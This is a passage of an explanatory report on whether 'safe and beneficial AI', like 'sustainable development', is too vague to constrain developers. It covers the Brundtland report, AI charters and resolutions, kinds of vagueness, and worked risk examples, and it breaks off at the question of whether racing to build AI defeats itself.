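# Whether "safe and beneficial AI", like "sustainable development", is too vague to constrain the developers who adopt it

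## What the two phrases mean and where they are used

AI companies, research institutes and, with small variations, governments use the phrase "safe and beneficial AI" to say what they want from artificial intelligence. Like "sustainable development", which a United Nations commission made famous in 1987, it is a general phrase, meaning a broad statement of aim without a test, threshold or deadline. A specific pledge specifies an act, a threshold or a date, so that an outsider could tell whether its maker kept it. For example, a company uses a general phrase when it promises to develop AI safely, but makes a specific pledge when it promises to publish its test results before every release.

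Hardly anyone objects to either phrase, which raises the worry that both are too vague to constrain the people who use them. A mining company and the villagers who oppose its mine can both favour sustainable development. Two AI companies can both promise safe and beneficial AI even if one tests its systems for six months and the other for a week. If the phrase fits both companies, it may not have restrained either of them. This matters because developers still largely decide what they test and when they release, and an outsider who objects may have little to point to except the developer's own words.

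Environmental writers have argued about "sustainable development" for almost forty years. Nobody seems to have published a full-length comparison of it with "safe and beneficial AI", so this report has to draw the parallel from two separate literatures, and it may hold only in part.

### The Brundtland definition

The World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future*, published in April 1987, gave the standard definition of sustainable development as development that meets people's present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". *Our Common Future* attaches two ideas to this definition. The first is need, with overriding priority for the essential needs of the world's poor. The second is limits, which are "not absolute" because they depend on the present state of technology and social organization, and people can improve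 both.

The UN General Assembly had set up the commission in 1983. Its chair was Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had been Norway's environment minister and then its prime minister, and people still call the document the Brundtland report. The members included foreign ministers, finance officials and science policymakers, and a clear majority came from developing countries. They held public hearings on five continents.

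The commission had to settle a quarrel between protecting the environment and growing the economy. Robinson (2004), in *Squaring the circle*, a history and partial defence of sustainable development, describes it as an attempt to bridge concerns about ecological damage and concerns about human development. Many environmentalists had learned from economists such as Herman Daly to want an economy that stops growing. The commission answered that poverty damages the environment, for instance when people with no other livelihood overuse their land, so the right kind of growth would help with both. It wanted income per head in developing countries to rise by at least 3 per cent a year, and it noted that the $13 trillion world economy could grow five- to tenfold in half a century. It also wrote that affluent people must live within the planet's ecological means. Robinson calls the result a "curious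 combination of radical and reformist elements", which seems right.

The commissioners knew that their definition left much open. At a hearing in Ottawa in May 1986, a group of US environment and development organizations had told them that a commonly accepted definition was still a challenge. The commissioners wrote in the World Commission on Environment and Development report that interpretations "will vary" while sharing certain features, and that each nation would have to work out its own policies. Brundtland added in her foreword that every member would have chosen different words if writing alone. The report does set some minimum conditions, including that development must not endanger the atmosphere, the waters, the soils or living beings, and that countries should use up minerals and fossil fuels no faster than acceptable substitutes arrive. These conditions are closer to a test than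 the famous definition is, though somebody still has to judge which substitutes are acceptable.

### "Safe and beneficial" in AI documents

The phrase "safe and beneficial AI" has no single author. An early source is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other large-scale risks. The 23 principles came out of a conference it held in California in January 2017. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk whose three co-founders took part, called them a major outcome of the meeting. The first principle gives the goal of AI research as "beneficial intelligence". The sixth asks that systems be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Requiring verification comes close to setting a test, but the principle does not specify who decides what is feasible.

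OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it "will attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it does not define "safe" or "beneficial". The only promise in the Charter with a trigger is that OpenAI will stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

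OpenAI later loosened the wording. On a later web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, it wrote that it is "building safe and beneficial AGI", with no mention of an attempt, and it told job applicants about "safe and beneficial AI". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote of making "safe systems" and no longer paired "safe" with "beneficial". By then, the company had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times, according to Fortune (2026).

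Governments have preferred three adjectives, "safe, secure and trustworthy", which President Biden put in the title of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). The order defines 33 terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful models, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set its own conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds determined who had to report, but they did not define which models were safe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and another of his orders (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review everything that agencies had done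 under Biden's.

The same three adjectives appear in the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), whose full title ends with "for sustainable development". *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reported that the Assembly adopted the US-led draft without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution does define such systems, though only non-military ones, as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy preserving, responsible, "sustainable development oriented", and respectful of human rights and international law. Most of these terms need definitions themselves, and one contains the phrase from 1987. The passage closest to a prohibition calls on states to stop using systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue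 risks" to human rights.

| Text | Year | Author | Wording | Is a test attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 2017 | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | "beneficial intelligence"; "safe and secure" | No. Verification only "where applicable and feasible" |
| Charter | 2018 | OpenAI | "safe and beneficial AGI" | No. The two-year trigger belongs to the promise to stop competing |
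| Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | President Biden, in the Federal Register | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Not to the phrase. A computing threshold decides who must report |
| Resolution 78/265 | 2024 | UN General Assembly | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | No. A definition made of further general terms |

The Charter and the executive order define their nouns but not their adjectives, even though the adjectives express what is being promised. The adjectives are also easy to swap. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology for law and policy, lists fourteen labels for desirable kinds of AI, including "responsible", "aligned", "human-centered" and "friendly", and acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The government version, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", is still in use. It was one of the four themes when all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July 2026 for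 the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### Four kinds of openness

People who call such phrases vague can have different faults in mind, and fixing one may not fix another. Waldron's *Vagueness in law and language* (1994) gives a philosophical account of the various problems of meaning that lawyers associate with the doctrine of "void for vagueness", under which US courts strike down laws too unclear to follow. Durant's *Seeing sense* distinguishes polysemy (several meanings), vagueness and contestability in general legal words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* also treats evaluative language and vague language as separate topics. In the debate over sustainable development, critics also call the phrase incoherent.

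A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. A "biweekly" meeting takes place either twice a week or every two weeks, and the speaker can clear this up by saying which. "Development" is ambiguous too. Robinson reports that academics and campaigners tended to prefer "sustainability" because they feared others would treat "development" as a synonym for growth. In AI, one reader may take "safe" to mean that a system will not do harm through its own faults, and another may take it to mean that criminals cannot easily misuse the system. A developer could make real progress on the first while doing little about the second.

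A **vague** word has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so some cases stay undecided. "Drive slowly past the school" clearly permits 10 miles an hour and forbids 60, but people could argue about 25. Setting a numerical limit ends the argument, though the exact number is a little arbitrary. Even if everyone agreed that "safe" AI means AI with a low risk of causing mass casualties, they would still have to say how low the risk must be.

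A contested concept is an evaluative idea with an agreed core whose proper application people dispute with reasons. Friends who want to split a restaurant bill fairly agree that nobody should pay more than their due. But one wants equal shares, another wants each to pay for what they ordered, and a third thinks the banker should pay for the student. Defining "fair" as equal shares would adopt the first friend's view without settling the dispute. "Beneficial" seems to be a contested concept too, since people disagree about who should benefit and in what order. The consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked capacity-building first while most other groups put safety first.

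An aim is **incoherent** if its parts cannot all be achieved together. If a couple plan to earn the same, spend more and save more, their plan is clear but impossible, and defining its terms more precisely would not help. Robinson reports that some critics consider sustainable development a contradiction in terms because growth conflicts with ecological limits. He compares it to squaring the circle, a problem from Greek geometry that was later proved impossible to solve with ruler and compass.

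It is less clear whether the AI phrase has the same defect. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and that it feared a race without time for adequate safety precautions. These aims seem more like a trade-off than a contradiction, because a developer can give up some speed for some safety. But if the race became fast enough, they would contradict each other, because no developer could both stay at the front and take the time that safety requires.

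### What it is for words to constrain

A phrase constrains someone if it makes them act differently than they otherwise would. For example, the World Commission on Environment and Development said that giving up a hydroelectric project because it would disturb a rare ecological system could count as progress. If a government wanted such a dam and could pay for it, but gave it up because of its commitment to sustainable development, the phrase constrained the government. If the government would have dropped the dam anyway for lack of money, the phrase did not constrain it, whatever reason it gave publicly.

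In this sense, a developer can keep a promise without being constrained by it. A company that would have tested its model for dangerous abilities anyway, perhaps from fear of lawsuits, has kept its promise of safety, but the promise has changed nothing. Nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without the promise, so the evidence has to be indirect. The most useful evidence is probably a sacrifice that the developer would otherwise have avoided, such as delaying a release or abandoning a product. Comparing developers who adopted the words with similar ones who did not would also help, if anyone can find a fair match.

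Even if "safe and beneficial AI" is vague, it may still constrain developers. The sign by the school is vague too, but it stops most people from driving past at 60. Precise rules can also fail to constrain people. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines above 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update that threshold six times within a decade as chips improved, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

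There are three main positions on whether phrases this open constrain the developers who adopt them. The first is that they bind nobody and let developers do, without consequence, what most of their audience took the words to forbid. The second is that the openness is useful because it lets people who disagree adopt a common aim and work out its content as they learn more. The third is that the wording matters less than the rules around it, above all who has the authority to interpret the phrase and what happens to a developer who falls short.

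## The case that "sustainable development" was too vague to bind anyone

Environmentalists distrusted "sustainable development" almost from the start. In 1991 Robert Gibson set out their complaints in *Probe Post*, a campaigners' magazine. According to Robinson, Gibson worried that the idea was vague, would attract hypocrites and would foster delusions. Robinson organised his own review around the same three worries twelve years later. Opinion polls showed unprecedented public concern for the environment in 1991, and governments were preparing for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, so politicians and companies had good reason to want a green phrase.

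Any of the three could explain why the phrase failed to bind the people who adopted it. A government can interpret a vague aim to fit what it already planned to do. A hypocrite adopts the aim without intending to change. And if the aim is a delusion, even a sincere government cannot achieve all of it and will have to give up some part, probably the one with the least support from voters.

### What to sustain, for whom and for how long

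Anyone who calls something sustainable must have in mind what should last. In *Sustainable Development (1987–2005)*, Redclift (2005) describes two rival answers. Some environmental economists want to sustain the stock of natural resources, or at least the critical part of it. Other writers want to sustain levels of production or consumption, which will have to rise as the population grows and as people in India, China and Brazil buy televisions and cars. A government pursuing the first goal would restrict some things that a government pursuing the second would promote.

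It is also unclear whose needs count, and which ones. Redclift (1993) complained in *Sustainable Development* that rich societies had turned the debate towards their own future needs and away from how they currently meet their needs at other people's expense. This is a little unfair to the commissioners, who gave overriding priority to the world's poor, although they did so just after the widely quoted sentence. Needs also change as countries develop. If one society decides that it needs fresh air and open spaces, and another wants more material wealth even if it brings pollution, the two will have trouble agreeing on what they owe future generations. Redclift was not satisfied with the usual answer that each society must decide for itself, because someone within the society still has to make the decision.

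The Oxford economist Beckerman (1994), in *'Sustainable Development'*, was harsher, calling the Brundtland definition "totally useless" as a criterion because people with different incomes and cultures disagree about what they need, so nobody can work out from it what to preserve. He also quoted the economists Ian Little and James Mirrlees, who asked whether a sustainable project has to last forever or just a long time. If a mine supports a town for thirty years and then closes, whether it counts as sustainable depends on a time limit that the commissioners did not set.

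The standard disagreement about what to sustain is between weak and strong sustainability, which David Pearce and his co-authors distinguished in 1989, as Robinson notes. Weak sustainability lets people replace lost natural resources with man-made wealth, such as machines and buildings, as long as the total does not fall. Strong sustainability requires people to maintain at least some natural resources, however much man-made wealth they accumulate.

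Suppose a country clears a forest worth 10 and builds a factory worth 12 after the cost of labour and materials. Natural wealth falls by 10 and man-made wealth rises by 12, so total wealth rises by 2. The project is sustainable on the weak reading, because later generations inherit more in total, but unsustainable on the strong reading, because they inherit less natural wealth. Supporters and opponents of the factory can both quote the Brundtland definition accurately, because it leaves open whether future generations will need the forest itself or only the income they could have earned from it.

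Two other passages in the report favour the strong reading. The World Commission on Environment and Development accepted that a forest might shrink in one part of a watershed and expand in another, provided that planners had considered the effects on soil, water and genetic diversity. It also wanted countries to "maintain the stock of ecological capital". If the country in the example could plant another forest worth 10 elsewhere for less than the factory was worth, and did so, both readings would allow the project. But the commissioners gave no general rule for trading forests for factories, and their definition became much better known than the passages around it.

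The choice between the weak and strong readings is an ambiguity, which a government could remove by announcing which one it meant, but some vagueness would remain. Under the weak reading, someone has to price the forest, and if the valuer sets the price at 13 instead of 10, the factory fails the test. A developer who gets to choose the valuer will probably get a figure that lets the project pass. Under the strong reading, someone has to judge whether the new forest really replaces the old one. Seminar's *Thinking about ecological sustainability* warns that ecosystems are not simple bank balances that grow at a fixed rate of interest. A change in one species can have unexpected effects on others, so two forests with the same price may not function in the same way.

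Beckerman cites a demanding standard from Harvey Brooks, who wanted measurable criteria that would let people with very different values agree on whether a development programme met them. The Brundtland definition clearly fails this test. Robinson thinks this vagueness may be a political advantage, just as diplomats find it useful to leave key terms undefined. But he accepts that people's definitions tend to follow their existing political and philosophical positions. If so, a government's interpretation of the phrase reflects what it already wanted, and the phrase is unlikely to change its mind.

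### How governments and companies took up the phrase

Gibson's second worry was who would use this freedom. In his 1993 essay, Redclift argued that sustainable development had caught on because people could use it to support many different agendas. He wrote that, like motherhood and God, it is difficult to disapprove of. In 2005, he reported that campaigners for global equality, huge corporations and local housing associations had all used the phrase to justify or embellish what they were doing.

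Business was well organised at the Earth Summit, where the Business Council for Sustainable Development and the International Chamber of Commerce spoke for global companies. The book *Changing Course* presented the views of more than a hundred companies. It helped to establish a flattering history in which companies had prevented pollution in the 1970s, begun to regulate themselves in the 1980s and were now making sustainability part of ordinary business. Redclift thinks some large companies took a more public stand in the 1990s to open up new markets. B&Q, a British hardware chain, argued that the environment was a central concern for its shareholders, staff and customers.

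A company can make money from doing something useful, so none of this is hypocrisy in itself. Redclift's other examples are more troubling. He cites research by Garcia Johnson on American chemical companies that spread voluntary environmental standards to Brazil and Mexico. The standards may well have been higher than the local ones, but they also favoured technologies the American companies had already developed, which put local competitors at a disadvantage. Redclift also cites Stephen Bunker, a critic of corporate greening, who argues that cleaner industry in one place can mean more environmental risk in another. For example, a manufacturer that closes its own dirty smelter and buys the same metal from a smelter abroad can report much lower emissions from its own operations, although the world's air may be no cleaner.

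Many environmentalists were most bothered by the reading of "development" as growth, which had led some of them to prefer the word "sustainability". Robinson reports that, to many of them, governments and industry seemed to be using the new language to move in the opposite direction from the one intended. The World Commission on Environment and Development had made this easy by listing "reviving growth" first among its critical objectives and "changing the quality of growth" second. It also wrote that growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year in industrial countries could be environmentally sustainable if those countries kept shifting towards activities that used less material and energy. A finance minister could quote the first half of that sentence as the Commission's endorsement of ordinary growth. The Commission itself used the phrase "long term sustainable growth".

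Politicians tended to stress growth. When President Clinton created a council on sustainable development, he told it to help "grow the economy and preserve the environment". Grant (1997), in *Sustainability, Part I*, a paper for a group that campaigns against population growth, complained that these goals were bound to conflict soon and that the council never really explored what sustainable development meant. The council did call for the US population to stabilise, but it also wanted growth in jobs, productivity, wages and profits. In *Sustainable Development*, an address at the World Bank, Daly (2002) said that development was then understood as growth in gross domestic product, led by global economic integration, and argued that this conflicted with sustainability.

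Robinson treats this hypocrisy as a separate problem from vagueness, though vagueness helps make it possible. He thinks the issue is less how people define sustainable development than how they measure it. Even a company with a clear definition can choose flattering measurements. Industry later responded largely with certification schemes.

These writings offer weaker evidence of appropriation than their indignant tone might suggest. The critics show that organisations committed to growth were comfortable with the phrase, which gives reason to doubt that it restrained them. But they seldom identify a dam, mine or factory that went ahead because its backers could call it sustainable. If a harmful project would have gone ahead under any slogan, the phrase did not cause the harm, even though it failed to prevent it.

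### Whether growth can be sustained

Robinson considers the third worry, delusion, the most serious. It includes the charge that "sustainable development" is incoherent, and Herman Daly made the best-known version of that charge.

Daly argued in *Sustainable Growth* (1993) that the economy is a subsystem of the earth's finite ecosystem. A growing economy takes up more and more of that ecosystem, so growth must stop by the time it takes up 100 per cent. Daly therefore called "sustainable growth" a "bad oxymoron". He accepted "sustainable development" as long as people understood it as getting better without getting bigger by adding material, as a library does when it replaces its worst books with good ones. But he thought people were using the term as a synonym for "sustainable growth", and he wanted to save it "from this perdition".

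His main target was the Brundtland report's figure of five- to tenfold growth, which Daly says the commission recommended and Robinson says it called for. The report is more careful. The World Commission on Environment and Development's *Our Common Future, Chapter 8* cites an estimate that world industrial output would have to rise by a factor of 2.6 to bring consumption of manufactured goods in developing countries up to the level of industrial ones. Given expected population growth, it says, a five- to tenfold increase "can be anticipated" by the time the world's population stabilises, and this has "serious implications" for ecosystems and natural resources. The report's overview says such an increase "will be needed" if poor countries are to catch up by then. So the figure is partly a forecast and partly a calculation of what equality would take. Daly was right, though, that the commission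 was enthusiastic about growth. It hoped for a "new era of economic growth" and considered growth "absolutely essential" for relieving poverty.

The commissioners were hoping for a large fall in the environmental damage done per unit of output. If output rises fivefold and total damage is to stay the same, damage per unit must fall by 80 per cent. If output rises tenfold, it must fall by 90 per cent. The table also gives the yearly rate if the growth takes fifty years, the period over which the commission thought the world economy could grow that much.

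| Growth in output | Cut in damage per unit to keep total damage constant | Yearly cut over 50 years | Cut in damage per unit to halve total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 80% | 3.2% | 90% |
| Tenfold | 90% | 4.5% | 95% |

The last column is there because Daly thought the economy was already too large. He cited damage to the ozone layer, acid rain and the build-up of greenhouse gases as evidence. If he was right, holding damage constant would not be enough.

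These conditions are demanding but not contradictory. A factory could logically cause a tenth of the damage per car that it causes now. Whether industry as a whole can do this is an empirical question that depends on technology, prices and politics. A contradiction would need stronger premises, such as a limit on how far damage per unit can fall. If engineers could never get it below a tenth of today's level, output could grow tenfold with no increase in total damage, but any further growth would increase it, so endless growth with constant damage would be impossible. Daly's argument works against endless physical growth. He points out that the earth could not tolerate a single grain of wheat doubling 64 times, which would produce about 18 billion billion grains. His argument does not refute the commissioners, who were talking about growth by a limited multiple over a limited time, measured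 in money.

Daly answered with estimates of resource use. He estimated that the United States, with 250 million of the world's 5.3 billion people, used about a third of the world's annual resource flows. For everyone to use as much as the average American, resource use would have to rise about sevenfold. He then cited an estimate by Vitousek and colleagues that humans already pre-empted a quarter of what the world's plants produce through photosynthesis, and 40 per cent on land. At most, the human share could therefore rise fourfold overall and two and a half times on land. The weak point in this argument is that limits on resources limit the money value of output only if each dollar of output continues to require about as much of nature as before. Daly conceded that efficiency would help, but he doubted that it would help enough, because the poor need food, clothing and shelter, which all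 require some minimum of physical resources. He suspected that development without growth could relieve a significant share of poverty, though less than half.

The World Commission on Environment and Development had done some of this arithmetic itself. It calculated that bringing developing countries up to industrial levels of energy use by 2025 would multiply the world's energy use by five, and concluded that the ecosystem could not stand it. With the existing mix of fuels, global warming and acidification probably ruled out even a doubling. If output grew fivefold and energy use could only double, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 60 per cent, and with tenfold growth by 80 per cent. The commission's own example of efficiency was redesigned appliances, which might use a third to a half less energy. The rest would have to come from cleaner fuels or further inventions. The commission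 seems to have seen this difficulty clearly and hoped for a solution, while admitting that the world had not yet found a safe and sustainable energy pathway.

There may also be social limits to growth. Robinson mentions Fred Hirsch's work on "positional goods", whose value depends on other people not having them. Even an economy that grows enough to give every family a car cannot give each of them the only house on a quiet beach. Robinson thinks that whether growth can continue within either kind of limit is partly a matter of demonstration, and that efficiency is a necessary step even if it proves insufficient. Believers in firm limits would reply that efficiency only postpones the collapse.

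Some critics thought the whole discussion of growth missed the point. One group objected that sustainable development values nature only for its use to people, when the world needs a new ethic. Another, more interested in society than in nature, objected that it avoids questions of power, exploitation and redistribution. Both would remain dissatisfied even if damage per unit fell by 95 per cent, which makes their complaint, as Robinson says, the hardest to resolve. It is also less relevant to whether the phrase binds anyone, because a government could faithfully pursue an aim that these critics think is wrong.

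### Beckerman's opposite complaint

Environmentalists feared that sustainable development would require too little of governments. Beckerman thought that one interpretation of it required far too much and the other required nothing new.

He began by observing that writers on the subject mix a technical claim, that a society can keep up some course of development, with a moral one, that it should. A poor country might open a mine that will be empty in twenty years and spend the proceeds on schools and farming. The mine is unsustainable, yet the country should probably dig it. A forestry project that could continue forever through replanting might still be a waste of money. So calling a project sustainable does not settle whether anyone ought to support it.

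Beckerman understood strong sustainability as a demand to preserve the environment as we find it in all its forms. He considered this "morally repugnant" because it would mean spending vast sums to save every one of several million beetle species while poor people lacked clean water and sanitation. Weak sustainability avoids this problem by allowing compensation for lost resources, which its advocates said should be enough to maintain human welfare. Beckerman replied that economists had always tried to maximise welfare, taking its distribution into account, so the new concept was redundant.

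He also thought that a rule against declining welfare was irrational. A woman might have to choose between two careers that differ only in pay. One pays 30 every year. The other pays 50, except for a few years in middle age when it pays 40. She would be foolish to refuse the second career because of the decline, since it pays more every year. The example is less decisive for a society, because the people who live through the decline may not be those who enjoyed the good years. Beckerman recognised this problem and argued that welfare economics could deal with it by giving weight to distribution.

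If Beckerman was right that weak sustainability was redundant, it could not constrain a government that was already maximising welfare across generations. But few governments do that, and Beckerman admitted that economic policy had tended to ignore environmental issues, particularly those with very long-run consequences. A principle that is redundant in theory can still make a difference to people who have been neglecting it.

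Daly answered Beckerman in Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski's *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (1995). He agreed that weak sustainability was a muddle and congratulated Beckerman on demolishing it. But he said that Beckerman had made up an "absurdly strong" version of strong sustainability in order to knock it down. In Daly's version, a country may let species go extinct and mine its minerals, but must keep its total natural capital intact, because natural and man-made capital are mostly complements. A sawmill, for example, is useless without a forest. When two things work only together, the scarcer one limits what people can produce, and Daly thought that nature was now the scarcer one. The number of fish in the sea now limits the catch, as the size of fishing fleets once did.

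Daly turned this into rules that an outsider could at least try to check. Waste should stay within what the environment can absorb. People should use renewable resources no faster than they regenerate, and non-renewable ones no faster than people develop renewable substitutes. An oil company would have to put part of its earnings into new energy supplies or energy efficiency, and could not satisfy the rule by investing in law schools or hamburger restaurants. These rules would forbid things that a welfare-maximising economist might allow, but they depend on how far man-made things can replace natural ones. Daly admitted some substitution at the margin, but thought the scope for it soon runs out.

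### Holding one charge without the others

These critics did not all agree with one another. Daly thought that sustainable growth was impossible and that people had misused "sustainable development" to promote it, but he did not consider the phrase too vague. In his reply to Beckerman, he argued that all important concepts are vague at the margins and that sustainable development is at least as clear as "money". Economists disagree about which bank deposits and loans count as money, yet they still find the concept indispensable. Beckerman thought the definitions of sustainable development were useless or redundant, and his argument did not rely on any limit to growth.

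An aim can be clear but impossible, like a couple's plan to spend more and save more on the same income. An aim can also be vague without being impossible or dishonest. Villagers who agree to look after their river may argue for years about how many fish each family should take, and meanwhile take fewer than before. People can also misuse precise words. A timber merchant who has never planted a tree can label his planks "from replanted forests" and gain an advantage over a more honest merchant until someone visits the forest.

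The charges therefore need different remedies. A definition would remove much of the vagueness, but it would not reduce the damage done by a ton of steel. Nor would it make the timber merchant honest, though his dishonesty would be easier to detect. Better technology might allow growth at a constant level of damage, but the minister with the forest and the factory could still choose whichever reading suited him.

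The phrase is least likely to bind anyone when the problems occur together. If the minister kept the forest, his country would forgo a gain of 2. If he clears it, he can adopt the weak reading and call the factory sustainable without lying, and he may get credit from voters who assumed that sustainable development meant keeping forests. Unless somebody makes him state which reading he is using, he gives up nothing by using the phrase.

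## The same case against "safe and beneficial AI"

A minister who wants a factory built can choose a definition of "sustainable" that permits it. A company that wants to release an AI system has even more freedom, because it can define both "safe" and "beneficial". Ambiguity is therefore the easiest of the environmental writers' criticisms to apply to "safe and beneficial AI". It is harder to prove that the aim is self-defeating, or that companies and governments have adopted the phrase only for its good reputation.

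### How much "safe" covers

Engineers used the word "safe" in a fairly settled way before AI researchers took it up. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a definition common in safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for things like car electronics. On this definition, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. This is vague, because each industry decides for itself what risk is acceptable, but it does narrow the kinds of harm that count. Safety engineers mostly worried about deaths, injuries, severe psychological damage and wrecked equipment.

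Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has since undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's name for the gradual widening of words to do with harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. People now also apply the word to new kinds of behaviour, such as office workers shunning a colleague, and to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts. "Safety" in AI has widened in both ways. It now covers new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring, damage to democracy and human extinction, and milder ones, such as the anxiety of people who rely heavily on chatbots.

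The meaning of "safety" had clearly widened by November 2023, when governments signed a declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. John Tasioulas, who directed an Oxford institute on the ethics of AI, complained that the declaration stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", including human rights and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. A government that promised safe AI in this sense was also promising sustainable development, with all the uncertainties of that phrase.

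Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the widening is progress, but they see a benefit for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Because "safety" covers so many harms, whoever writes a safety case has to specify which ones it addresses, and that would make the claim clearer. But a company can advertise a model as safe without writing a safety case, and its customers may never ask which harms the company meant.

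*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three views of what AI safety researchers do. The broadest is that they try to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. A narrower view is that they concentrate on catastrophes, mostly from future systems. The third is that they apply the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each is. A company might spend its whole safety budget on preventing its chatbot from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and nothing on checking whether its recruitment tool unfairly rejects women. Someone concerned with catastrophes may think this company takes safety very seriously, while someone who holds the broadest view will think it has neglected a large part of the job.

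Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad idea, partly because they think it would do more to reduce harm by leading governments to listen to experts on bias and privacy as well as experts on catastrophe. They also argue that the idea is not too broad to mean anything, because it excludes research on how AI could help people flourish, which aims to do good rather than to reduce harm. If they are right, "safe" and "beneficial" are separate requirements, and AI could meet the first without meeting the second. But they are defining the boundary of a research field, and a company can choose whichever boundary it likes when it reports on its safety work.

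An even more convenient reading counts a system as safe if it does what its builders intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises builders for using this reading to "abdicate safety", since a system can meet its specification and still hurt people. A debt collector's chatbot that frightens pensioners into skipping meals may be doing what the debt collector wanted. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that influential reports often use "AI safety" for the full range of risks from advanced AI, but it defines the term as the avoidance of unintended harm. Under that definition, the chatbot is not a safety problem if the debt collector meant to frighten people.

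### Beneficial to whom, and compared with what

Writers on AI have argued less about "beneficial" than about "safe", perhaps because companies talk about it less. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The articles from 2024 used "safe" and related words 687 times and referred to benefiting humanity 18 times, though the second count may not include every use of "beneficial".

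To judge whether an AI system is beneficial, people need to know who is supposed to benefit, what would have happened without the system and how long to wait before assessing the results. The judgment depends heavily on these answers, as a hypothetical example shows.

A company is deciding whether to release a new AI system. Ten million users would each gain $100 a year, mostly in time saved, and 100,000 other people would each lose $2,000 a year because the system took over some of their work. There would also be a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster, such as the collapse of a payments network, that would cost $500 billion.

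| Question | Calculation per year | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gains exceed the ordinary losses? | $1,000 million − $200 million = $800 million | Yes |
| Do they still, after counting the risk of disaster? | $800 million − ($500 billion ÷ 1,000) = $300 million | Yes |
| Does everyone benefit? | 100,000 people lose $2,000 each | No |
| Is it safe if people tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster? | The chance equals the limit | Only just |
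| Is it safe if they tolerate only 1 in 10,000? | The chance is ten times the limit | No |

The company could truthfully call the release beneficial, since it leaves people $300 million a year better off on average, but a union whose members are among the 100,000 would be right to deny that it benefits everyone. The company could compensate the 100,000 by collecting $20 from each user, which would raise the $200 million and still leave each user $80 better off. If it does not, its defence has the same form as weak sustainability, which accepts a loss as long as the total goes up.

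So far the alternative has been never to release the system. Suppose the company could instead delay release for six months to make improvements that cut the yearly chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000. The expected cost of disaster would fall from $500 million a year to $50 million. The company would give up half of the first year's ordinary gains, but the remaining six months would be worth $375 million on average, compared with $300 million for a full year of the riskier version. Releasing now therefore does harm compared with waiting. But if engineers could finish the same improvements in six months while people were already using the system, releasing now would be worth $525 million in the first year and would again be better than waiting.

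The length of the period also matters. In any one year the disaster will almost certainly not happen, and the company can report a benefit of $800 million. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 per cent, and a single disaster would cancel out 625 years of ordinary gains.

Whether the release is safe depends on the limit somebody sets for the yearly chance of disaster. A company that only compared averages would accept any chance up to 1 in 625, where the expected loss equals the ordinary gain. People outside the company might well prefer a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is sixteen times stricter, because many of those who would suffer in the disaster are not users and never agreed to the risk.

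Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations are pressing for their own. They contrast this with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave others to decide which risks society will accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the same as the risks of everyday life.

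Starr's limit looks like the 1 in 10,000 in the example, but it applies to each person's chance of dying, not to the chance of a disaster. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing an accident that would kill one in a hundred of a city's residents. Each resident's chance of dying is then 1 in 100,000 a year, well within Starr's limit. Yet the accident is ten times too likely for anyone who tolerates only a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster. So a company that publishes a number without explaining what it measures still leaves the meaning of "safe" open.

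### Whether building it first defeats itself

The obvious objection to OpenAI's wish to be at the cutting edge is that a company cannot make AI safe by rushing to build it, because rushing adds to the danger.

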